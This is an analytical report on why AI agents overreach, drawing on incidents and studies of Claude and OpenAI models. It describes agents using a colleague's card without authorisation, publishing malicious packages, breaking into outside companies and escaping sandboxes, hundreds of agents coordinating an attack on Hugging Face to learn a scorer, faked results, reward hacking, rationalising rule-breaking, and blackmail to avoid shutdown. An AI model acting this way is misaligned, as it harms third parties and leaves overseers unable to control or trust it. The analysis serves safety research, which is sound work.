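A clearer case of an agent seeking money comes from a 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model attempted a capture-the-flag task in an environment that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Its plan required an account on a public site for software packages, and the rest of the plan went well outside a reasonable scope. To register, it needed an email address, and to get one it sought a phone number, which it would have to pay for. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it used a free email provider instead.

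Money was thus several steps away from the flag, and Anthropic describes no further search for money after the free route worked. An agent that generally aimed to acquire resources would have had reason to keep looking. One run can't show what the model's aims were, but this behavior fits seeking money as a means to another goal better than anything known about ROME does.

The length of the runs may also have mattered, since those in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a purchase to help the agent before the run ended. If developers lengthen training tasks, as Harris expects, and give agents access to real or simulated shops, money will be useful in more tasks.

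The search took place in an evaluation, so it earned no training reward, and it also failed. But Anthropic does describe unauthorised payment during training. In one simulated task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but saw only a colleague's card and none assigned to it. It wrote that using the card without clear authorisation was potentially financial misuse, then used it, reasoning that this was a sandbox. In other tasks, the model guessed card numbers or security codes.

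Anthropic found such behaviour mostly in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. If the ticket task was one of the flawed tasks, and its verifier checked only for a ticket, it had the same structure as OpenAI's timestamp task and rewarded the misuse of the card. Anthropic doesn't say how the verifier worked or what reward the rollout received.

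On certain interactive tasks, the share of episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or risky acts as simulated fell from about 0.65% early in reinforcement learning to 0.14% late in it. This is some indirect evidence that training did not strongly reinforce such acts. But the measure includes only episodes in which the model wrote down the excuse, so it would also fall if the model kept using other people's cards and stopped giving it.

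## What trained agents do when the limits of a task are unclear

People who give an agent a task rarely list everything it must leave alone. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder, for example, expects it to work out which files are rubbish. Outcome rewards seldom test that judgement, because a verifier that checks only whether the rubbish is gone will pass an agent that deleted everything. Tests of trained models can show how agents guess at their limits, and what they do when they know the limits but can't finish the task within them.

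### Ordinary tasks with a permitted route

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 tasks to measure how coding agents make such guesses. In one, a folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live system. The user casually asks for a clean-up. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agent products in the study deleted the backup.

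Qu and colleagues kept a task only if an agent could complete it without doing anything forbidden, so all 500 should be solvable. They also tested each task with three scripted patterns of behaviour (cautious, moderate and overeager) and kept it only if the overeager script broke more limits than the cautious one. An action counted against a real agent if the prompt hadn't authorised it, even by implication, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive place, such as a folder of login keys. The study covers about 7,500 runs of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with six underlying models.

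Every task came in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code never overstepped when the passage was included, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. The significance test that Qu and colleagues report is consistent with 76 pairs of runs, including 13 in which Claude Code overstepped only without the passage. Removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model they could compare across products.

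They treat the passage as a flaw in test design, since an agent that can read its limits doesn't have to infer them. But an agent that had learned to disregard limits, or that wanted access for its own sake, would presumably have ignored the passage at least occasionally, and none did in the 76 runs. Most of what this study measures therefore looks like agents misjudging their limits rather than defying them, although a true rate of up to about 4% could still produce no cases in so few runs.

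The harness made an even larger difference than the passage. The three harnesses that let the agent act without checking had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. Its training was the same in every harness, so training can't explain that range. Within a single harness, rates differed between models by up to 15.9 points, and training may well explain some of that difference.

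Few of the actions that Qu and colleagues describe would give an agent more power. Some tasks do tempt it to read credentials it doesn't need, but deleting a backup gains it nothing. Training could leave this carelessness in place without rewarding it. If every attempt at a clean-up task removes the junk and so earns the same reward, the group-relative rule neither encourages nor discourages attempts that also delete the backup.

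### Clear rules and a blocked route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko address resource acquisition more directly. They wrote seven tasks of the sort a remote office assistant might get, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that breaks a written policy. In one, the agent must submit a training job to a GPU queue before a deadline. It has its own account and can request a larger quota, but it could instead use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. In another, it must keep a cloud service running on a limited budget, and the shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

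Each task has eight versions. The baseline forbids the shortcut and leaves the official procedure open. The other versions change one thing at a time, for instance by making the rules vaguer, raising the stakes, telling the agent that somebody is watching, or blocking the official procedure. Two versions permit the shortcut. In one of those the shortcut is also useless, which tests whether agents take it for some other reason. Ten models attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the system for evidence of the shortcut, so the count of shortcuts doesn't depend on how agents explained their actions.

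Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in about 57 of those runs, a rate of 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Some of the 86 may not have been overreach, because the total includes versions of the task that permitted the shortcut.

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate at which agents took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. This was the largest effect of any change. The totals imply that agents took the shortcut in 16% to 28% of the runs where the official procedure was blocked, and in about 2% to 4% of the rest.

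The second range is hard to reconcile with a general aim of gaining resources, at least in most of these models. An agent with that aim should take a better account or another team's credits whether or not it needs them, and these agents rarely did. The first range fits a habit of looking elsewhere when the permitted route fails. But agents stayed within the rules in more than seven out of ten blocked runs, which suggests that the habit is weak or that a written policy restrains it. The tasks were also easy (agents completed 98.9% of them when the official procedure was open), so the study provides little evidence about an agent that has been failing at a hard task for a day.

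### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were in that position in July 2026 on ExploitGym, which tells an agent to break into a given program through one specified vulnerability and warns that other routes will not count. ExploitGym estimates that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of its 898 tasks, or at least about 270. OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 198, so if that estimate is right, they have "solved" at least 70 of the impossible tasks, presumably by some route that nobody intended.

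OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on 7 July, with its cyber safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed what followed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its assigned vulnerability could not yield the flag, and asked for ideas in a message that agents in other sandboxes could find. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

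The agents ran their own code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nearly all the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped it held records of other ExploitGym runs, from which they could learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of the first message, they had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the assigned vulnerability. METR and Redwood Research understand that OpenAI was running no such check, so much of the agents' later effort, including the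 attack, went into getting past an obstacle that didn't exist.

OpenAI explains the incident more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood Research think the agents were motivated more by understanding the scorer than by stealing answers, since many were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR and Redwood's interpretation seems better supported because it draws on messages and reasoning from the agents that took part. It also makes the incident more informative about what the agents had learned.

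These agents cared a great deal about how a flag would look to a judge, which an agent with only a habit of seeking access when tools fail would have no particular reason to do. One agent proposed an experiment to learn about the scorer, then dropped its own version shortly before submitting because it estimated that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. Another agent, which was assigning work to many others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also supply ExploitGym's target programs, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when nobody found a connection. Both agents seem to have been trying to score well more than to gain access. However, other agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging and other systems with no obvious link to any scorer, so this may not be true of all 700.

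Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, to get information for the other agents. This can be consistent with score-seeking, because many of them thought they had nothing left to lose. They had already seen a generated flag and assumed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large work allowance left hesitated before such an experiment, then reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" and agreed. An agent that expects to fail loses nothing by helping others, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings.

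The limits of the task were fairly clear to these agents. METR and Redwood Research found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it because they thought it would help the group. This failure differs from the deleted backup, and stating the rules in the prompt would be less likely to fix it.

### Longer runs and more chances

OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning allowances, some far larger than its products offer. Agents with larger allowances were more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. Longer runs also give an agent more time to come across the board, so this pattern could appear even if long reasoning doesn't weaken restraint. An agent with a 2% chance of finding the board in any given hour would have an 18% chance over ten hours and a 62% chance over two days, with no change in its attitude to the rules.

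Agents' behaviour after finding the board at least partly supports this duller explanation. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% joined in, most of them quickly. If nearly every agent that finds the board joins the attack, the number that join depends mainly on how many find it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show agents the board at different points in their runs and compare how many joined.

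### What the investigators could and couldn't see

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all selected because the agents had used the message board. METR and Redwood Research can describe in detail what those agents did, but not how the tens of thousands of others behaved. Some of the others presumably also had impossible tasks and stayed in their sandboxes. Without their transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often an agent with an impossible task oversteps.

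The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators had no access to the internal research model that ran the other 95%. They caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

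OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR says it was aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

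Anthropic has described four incidents in which the limits of the task were unclear, all in capture-the-flag evaluations built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In each incident, a model working alone gained access to outsiders' systems.

| Model | State of the permitted route | What the agent did |
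|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly open, but its plan relied on a public software site | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Closed when the target machine shut down partway through | Broke into neighbouring systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open, but some 1,800 actions had failed | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user records |
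| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed when the agent accidentally made its target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and collected more credentials |

In three of the four cases, the agent tried routes outside the permitted one after that route had closed or had failed for a long time, as in the ExploitGym tasks. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from just after its target disappeared and added a way to end an impossible task without penalty. The model used it within four turns in every replay. Neither model appeared to seek access for its own sake. An agent that stops gets no more outcome reward than one that fails, so training on such tasks gives it little reason to stop unless the designer adds one.

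Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, and the models responded to different things. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted this and assumed that the organisers had arranged it. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read things but changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Qu and colleagues found a similar effect with their passage about consent.

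Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if three turns came between. A model is unlikely to forget an instruction within three turns, so losing track of old instructions doesn't seem enough to explain why it overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity outweighs the instructions it was given.

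It is also unclear what Mythos 5 believed about its situation. It repeatedly wrote that the internet it could reach was simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now calls the model's reasoning biased. When separate copies of the model were shown each result from the run on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about only about 1% of them during the run. An agent's written account of its limits may be partly an excuse for crossing them, which is a problem for any study that uses transcripts to separate honest mistakes from knowing violations.

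After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such cases are rare at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how often agents overreach when they have the opportunity, since most of these agents probably never had an impossible task and an open route to the internet at the same time. METR has signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred.

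### Simulated escapes

Because there have been few real incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them and ran eight of its models through each. The first simulation is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that has no solution within its scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. The simulation also draws on an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported from its own work with Mythos 5. Anthropic says it plans to assess those transcripts as well.

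The second simulation gives an agent tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Here Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross the sandbox boundary.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
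| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's caption for the escape results calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70% against 59% for Mythos 5. The gap may be within the margin of error. The mistake still matters because Anthropic presents Mythos 5 as an outlier. It clearly is one in the capture-the-flag task, where no other model exceeds 39%, but in the escape tasks it is close to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Attempts to leave the sandbox were therefore common in Anthropic's models well before Mythos 5.

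The models also rank quite differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, while Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave most often but was fairly restrained in the capture-the-flag test. The simulations therefore don't measure a single general tendency to overreach.

The absolute rates are probably even less informative than the rankings. A language model ran the simulations as an automated tester and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every capture-the-flag run that ended in severe harm, the tested model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give its models impossible tasks with ambiguous permissions.

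### Inferring training from behaviour

Overreach by a finished model is weak evidence that training rewarded it, mainly because other training histories would produce the same behaviour. Suppose the chance that a model's training rewarded overreach is initially put at 50%. Suppose also that a model rewarded for overreach would overreach in 60% of impossible tasks, and that a model not rewarded for it would still do so in 40%, because it is persistent and its training data included a lot about breaking into computers. Seeing the model overreach once should then raise the probability that training rewarded it only from 50% to 60%. The evidence would be much stronger if models not rewarded for overreach almost never did it, but nobody has established that.

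More cases add little evidence if they all come from the same model and the same kind of task. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two models and were reading each other's messages, so they amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations. The link to training comes from OpenAI's separate finding that its models had sometimes been rewarded for similar behaviour.

A cautious harness or a clear statement of scope can hide a model's tendency, so a low rate doesn't show that training was harmless. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the harness and instructions from its coding product cut the rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by more than 99%, with no change to the model. Qu and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4.6 support the same conclusion on everyday tasks. Comparing two models to learn about their training therefore requires using the same harness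 and prompt for both.

Models' behaviour is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning on agent tasks inevitably teaches them to break out of their sandboxes when stuck. If it did, Mythos 5.1 should have tried at least occasionally, and newer Anthropic models should not be doing better than older ones. Anthropic may have repaired the environments that rewarded such behaviour, or added other training that suppressed it. It suspects that fixing environments helped but has not confirmed a cause. Comparing finished models can't separate these two explanations. That would take experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

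## Whether reinforcement learning, pretraining or the prompt is responsible

A model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to continue an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers, and afterwards use reinforcement learning to reward it for results. When someone runs the model, a prompt and a harness specify its task and tools. Any of these could explain why an agent overreaches, and all of them can contribute at once.

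The explanations do lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Over the course of reinforcement learning | With different prompts and harnesses | What should reduce overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning rewarded it | Rare at first, then more common, mainly on tasks like those where it paid | Some overreach under most ordinary prompts | Retraining without the environments that rewarded it |
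| Pretraining supplied it | Present as soon as the model can use tools | Some overreach under most ordinary prompts | Different text in pretraining, or later training that counteracts it |
| The prompt or harness invites it | Depends on the prompt at every stage | Large differences for the same model, small ones between models given the same prompt | Clearer limits, or a harness that checks before acting |

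Pretraining's role is hard to test directly. A model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text and makes a poor agent, so tests of a model "before reinforcement learning" usually use one that has already been fine-tuned to imitate demonstrations.

### Which evidence counts for most

A trend across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, is the weakest evidence for any of these explanations. If the developer counts overreach in the training rollouts, as OpenAI did when it found a rise in probing, a change in the tasks can produce the trend. Giving every checkpoint the same test removes that problem, but later checkpoints are also more capable and may try things that earlier ones couldn't.

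Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning is somewhat better, if both versions take the same test with the same prompt. This measures the effect of the whole stage, including any safety training within it, but can't isolate the environment responsible. The result also depends on which model is chosen as the "before" model. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, imitation accounted for almost three-quarters of the agent's improvement on a separate benchmark, so anyone who tested only the first and last models might have credited reinforcement learning with all of it.

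Retraining is the best way to find out whether something in training caused a behaviour. The developer starts two runs from the same checkpoint, changes one environment or group of environments in one of them, and gives both resulting models the same test. Any difference larger than the usual variation between runs comes from the change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to use retraining. METR's proposal also includes searching training data for similar behaviour and running the models again in similar situations. These methods are less expensive but provide weaker evidence.

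Changing only the prompt or harness is just as clean an experiment and takes much less compute, because the model stays the same. It can show what triggers or restrains overreach in a given model, but not how the model developed that tendency.

### A model trained to reward hack

Anthropic has come closest to the retraining experiment, using a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent gets a capture-the-flag task with no honest solution and a warning that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability won't count. It can get the flag only by taking over a simulated package service and then breaking into a simulated Hugging Face. It can also find notes from other agents that explain how to do this. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

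None of eight production models attacked in any version of the simulation. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. The error bar runs from roughly 26% to 52%, which is consistent with 19 attacks in 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, their true attack rates could be as high as about 7%, but the gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

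Of the eight comparison models, only ordinary Opus 4.8 is a good control, because it presumably shares most of the variant's training. The other seven differ from the variant in many ways. Even the comparison with Opus 4.8 is between two whole training histories, so it can't show which of the flawed environments mattered.

The variant comes from a 2026 study that Anthropic described in the post *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. According to Anthropic, the study shows that reward hacking learned in flawed environments can develop into serious misbehaviour elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), also linked reward hacking in training to sabotage and deception in other settings.

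This is good evidence that flawed training can make a model willing to attack, but little evidence of how often ordinary training does. For the variant, the researchers deliberately chose environments that encouraged hacking. In an ordinary run, flawed environments are included by accident among many that work, and the developer tries to find and fix the flawed ones. To use the variant to estimate the effect in an ordinary model, one would have to know what share of ordinary environments reward a hack, how often agents find it, and how the effect grows with the number of rewarded hacks.

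The effect of having fewer rewarded hacks is probably the hardest to guess. If the effect is proportional, a training run with a hundredth as many rewarded hacks would produce a model that attacked about 0.4% of the time, and 50 test runs would miss this four times in five. But there might be no effect below some threshold, or training in the working environments might undo some of the damage.

The zeros suggest an upper limit on the effect of ordinary training at Anthropic, whose production models also trained in flawed environments. Anthropic found flawed tasks in the training of Mythos 5, but whatever hacking they rewarded wasn't enough to make the model attack in this test. It may have been enough for something less elaborate, since ordinary Opus 4.8 tried to leave its sandbox in 35% of runs of another simulation. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ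 in their attempts to escape, but it hasn't confirmed this.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines smaller flaws. It trains language models by reinforcement learning in four environments, each with a loophole that nobody tells the model to use. A model can gain reward by behaving safely only when it seems to be in a test, overstating its confidence in its answers, copying text to raise an automatic score, or altering a score field that the designers left exposed. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes. In some cases their normal performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only the usual scores would have missed the problem.

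Only the exposed score field has much in common with gaining permissions. The more useful result is that the tricks carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". This is more transfer than one would expect from a habit tied to a single loophole, but less than from a general aim.

The tricks also passed from a capable teacher model to student models that learned by imitating it. A student might therefore overreach even though its own reinforcement learning never rewarded overreaching. Comparing the student before and after reinforcement learning would then not reveal the cause, and investigators would need to examine the teacher's training. This could happen in practice, because the agents built by Alibaba's team and by Normann and colleagues both learned partly from stronger models' rollouts.

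In several cases, a trick that a model learned through reinforcement learning was more persistent than the same trick learned by imitation. Two models could therefore behave identically in a test but need different amounts of further training to correct.

### Changing only the prompt or harness

The harness and system prompt can matter a lot. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on ExploitGym, a product's harness and system prompt cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the plainer prompts that OpenAI uses for research models.

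However, the figure is rough. OpenAI gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. It says in one place that the harness came from ChatGPT and in another that it came from Codex, its coding product. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. The prompt is a plausible cause, since the Codex prompt encourages models to stay within bounds. METR's investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

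Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident are easier to interpret because they change one thing at a time. The full results also separate reading from more serious actions.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get round a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
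| A banner on the company's system refusing access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of these percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row. If there were 48, the banner reduced the number of replays with more serious actions from ten to one, and the true rate with the operator's note could still be several per cent.

The lack of an instruction doesn't fully explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, because the model could have worked out most of the answer itself. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that it had none. Without such questions, it raised the issue in only 1.5% of replays. So the model could recognise that it lacked permission but rarely did so unprompted. The operator's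 note made up for this, but different training might have done so too.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing a malicious package, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said this from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed what it did next. A single unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

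Instructions also quickly became less effective on Mythos 5. When the reminder of its scope came one turn earlier, the model stopped in 55% of replays instead of 90%. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A rule stated only at the start of such a long run may have little effect by the end, and a test that measures only the next action will overstate the prompt's effect.

Models sometimes overreach even when the limits are clear, which suggests that unclear limits are not the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on cyber tasks attempted actions outside the scope of the tasks, which it calls cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that each task had clear rules and a defined route to the solution. GPT-5.4's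 cheating rate was 14.1%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

These two findings mean that the prompt can't be the only cause. They aren't evidence for reinforcement learning over pretraining, though, because these models went through both.

Another test is to keep the text the same and change the model. Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts of the incidents, each cut off just before a harmful step. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time, ordinary Opus 4.8 about 80%, and Opus 5 every time. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the models. But in the transcript of the internal research model, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

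Training therefore matters a good deal even when the prompt is fixed, but it doesn't seem to produce a single level of caution that a model applies everywhere. (The test is also a little artificial, since most of the models were continuing somebody else's work, and the researchers looked at only one turn.)

### Anthropic's search for the cause of biased reasoning

The most detailed attempt to trace a fault back to training concerns the reasoning behind overreach more than overreach itself. Anthropic studied what it calls "biased reasoning", a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. Mythos 5 did this when it interpreted signs of the real internet as part of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to bring out the tendency and ran each one five times per model. Another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

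Ordinary Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were both under 2. Anthropic also tested the two newest models at different stages of reinforcement learning. Opus 5 fell from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 late, and Mythos 5.1 stayed low throughout.

Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in the training rollouts themselves. Anthropic used a model to flag rollouts in which the agent recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then did so.

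| Stage of reinforcement learning | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Midway | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

In 42% of the rollouts flagged for Mythos 5, the model justified its actions by saying the tests wouldn't check them. We would expect an outcome reward to encourage this reasoning, because an agent that correctly spots a rule the verifier doesn't enforce can break it without losing reward, and breaking it is sometimes easier. But the rates in the table fell for two models and barely changed for the other three, when they should have risen if reinforcement learning were steadily teaching models to reason their way around restrictions.

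This is a serious problem for the simple view that more reinforcement learning means more overreach. But Anthropic doesn't report whether flagged rollouts scored better than unflagged ones on the same tasks, so some tasks may have rewarded the behaviour while the rest of training reduced it. The tasks also differed between models. And it is unclear how closely the mild forms are related to the severe one, since Mythos 5.1 has about the same flagged rate as Opus 4.6 but a much better score in the scenarios.

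Counts like these also depend on what models write down. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and MIRI quotes a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. If it is typical for about 28% of episodes to lack one, a flat count could hide an increase in reward hacking that models don't mention. OpenAI's rising count of probing has the same limitation, although the error there could go in either direction.

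Anthropic suggests that training could also cause the behaviour without rewarding it. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it isn't sure. That assumption is usually correct in training, but in the incidents it was wrong, and the model used it to justify attacks on real systems. Repairing broken tasks would not fix this, because working tasks are simulated too.

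The strongest part of the inquiry is a retraining experiment. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5 and continued training it in two ways. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2 in the 12 scenarios. The continuation that became Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1, and the other, which included more alignment environments, ended at about 2.8. These environments teach appropriate limits, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the agent only if it accepts this.

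A penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions may also have contributed to the gap. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with early alignment environments and one without. The version without them, which became Mythos 5, also got new rewards that applied this penalty. A model that has learned not to ask questions may be more inclined to assume that it has permission. Unless the continuation with more alignment environments had the same penalty, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

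Alignment environments could reduce biased reasoning whether it came from flawed tasks, pretraining or something else, so their success wouldn't identify the cause. Anthropic acknowledges that it found no single root cause and doesn't know why Mythos 5 was worse than other recent models.

In the closing discussion, Anthropic says that its reward-hacking study and its experience since Claude Sonnet 3.7 make it more confident that cleaner environments help prevent failures like those in the four incidents. This confidence seems reasonable for the attacks and escapes, where the Opus 4.8 variant provides direct evidence, but less so for biased reasoning, where the evidence is mostly about what reduces it. Anthropic also acknowledges that broad conclusions are hard to draw, because the incidents involved models trained months apart and by different methods. Its researchers sometimes disagreed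 about what the evidence meant.

### The evidence on pretraining

The direct test would be to pretrain two models, one without the text suspected of teaching overreach, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Pretraining a large model is expensive, and no developer appears to have published such a comparison for agents that overreach, so the available evidence is indirect.

The timing of biased reasoning is some evidence that the tendency began before reinforcement learning. In Opus 5, the early checkpoint was the worst of the three, and in Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the flagged rate was highest early on. If reinforcement learning had created the tendency, early checkpoints should show the least of it. The tendency probably came from pretraining or the imitation of example answers. However, the early checkpoints had already been through some reinforcement learning, and a few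 weeks of rewards could have had an effect.

A second clue is that models have shown behaviour that coding tasks are unlikely to have rewarded. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found the same kind of behaviour in an assessment it ran while training Claude 4. The models may have picked it up from text, as Amodei suspects they do with power-hungry characters, or a broader tendency may have carried over from tasks that rewarded something else.

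Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* shows that changing a model's training data can change how often, in tests, it engages in blackmail, sabotages research or frames somebody for a crime. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, most of which consisted of invented scenarios with temptations like those in the tests. The largest dataset contained about 85 million tokens. The "difficult advice" dataset, which had only 3 million tokens and didn't imitate the tests, gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

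If so little text can improve a model's conduct in situations the text doesn't describe, text in pretraining could plausibly worsen that conduct. But these datasets were used after pretraining, and the result is again evidence about a remedy.

OpenAI plans to add pretraining data about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and to filter out machine-written text that might introduce bad behaviour. These plans show that OpenAI thinks pretraining can help, but they aren't evidence that pretraining caused the attack on Hugging Face.

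### How the causes combine

Pretraining may matter mostly by influencing which actions a model attempts during reinforcement learning, since training can't reinforce an action that no rollout attempts. Suppose one model, because of the text it has read, overreaches in one attempt in a hundred on a broken task, and another does so in one attempt in a thousand. The same flawed environment will then start to reinforce overreach about ten times sooner in the first model, so both the environment and the text seem partly responsible.

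Earlier training may also affect what a model learns from a rewarded action. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training environments determine a model's motives even less than they determine its actions. One agent might break out of a sandbox because it believes the user would want it to, and another because it has stopped caring about limits. Both would get the same reward, but it would strengthen different reasoning in each. The essay concludes that developers might be able to preserve good motives even in environments that reward power-seeking. It also warns that the character a model acquires before reinforcement learning may not last through it.

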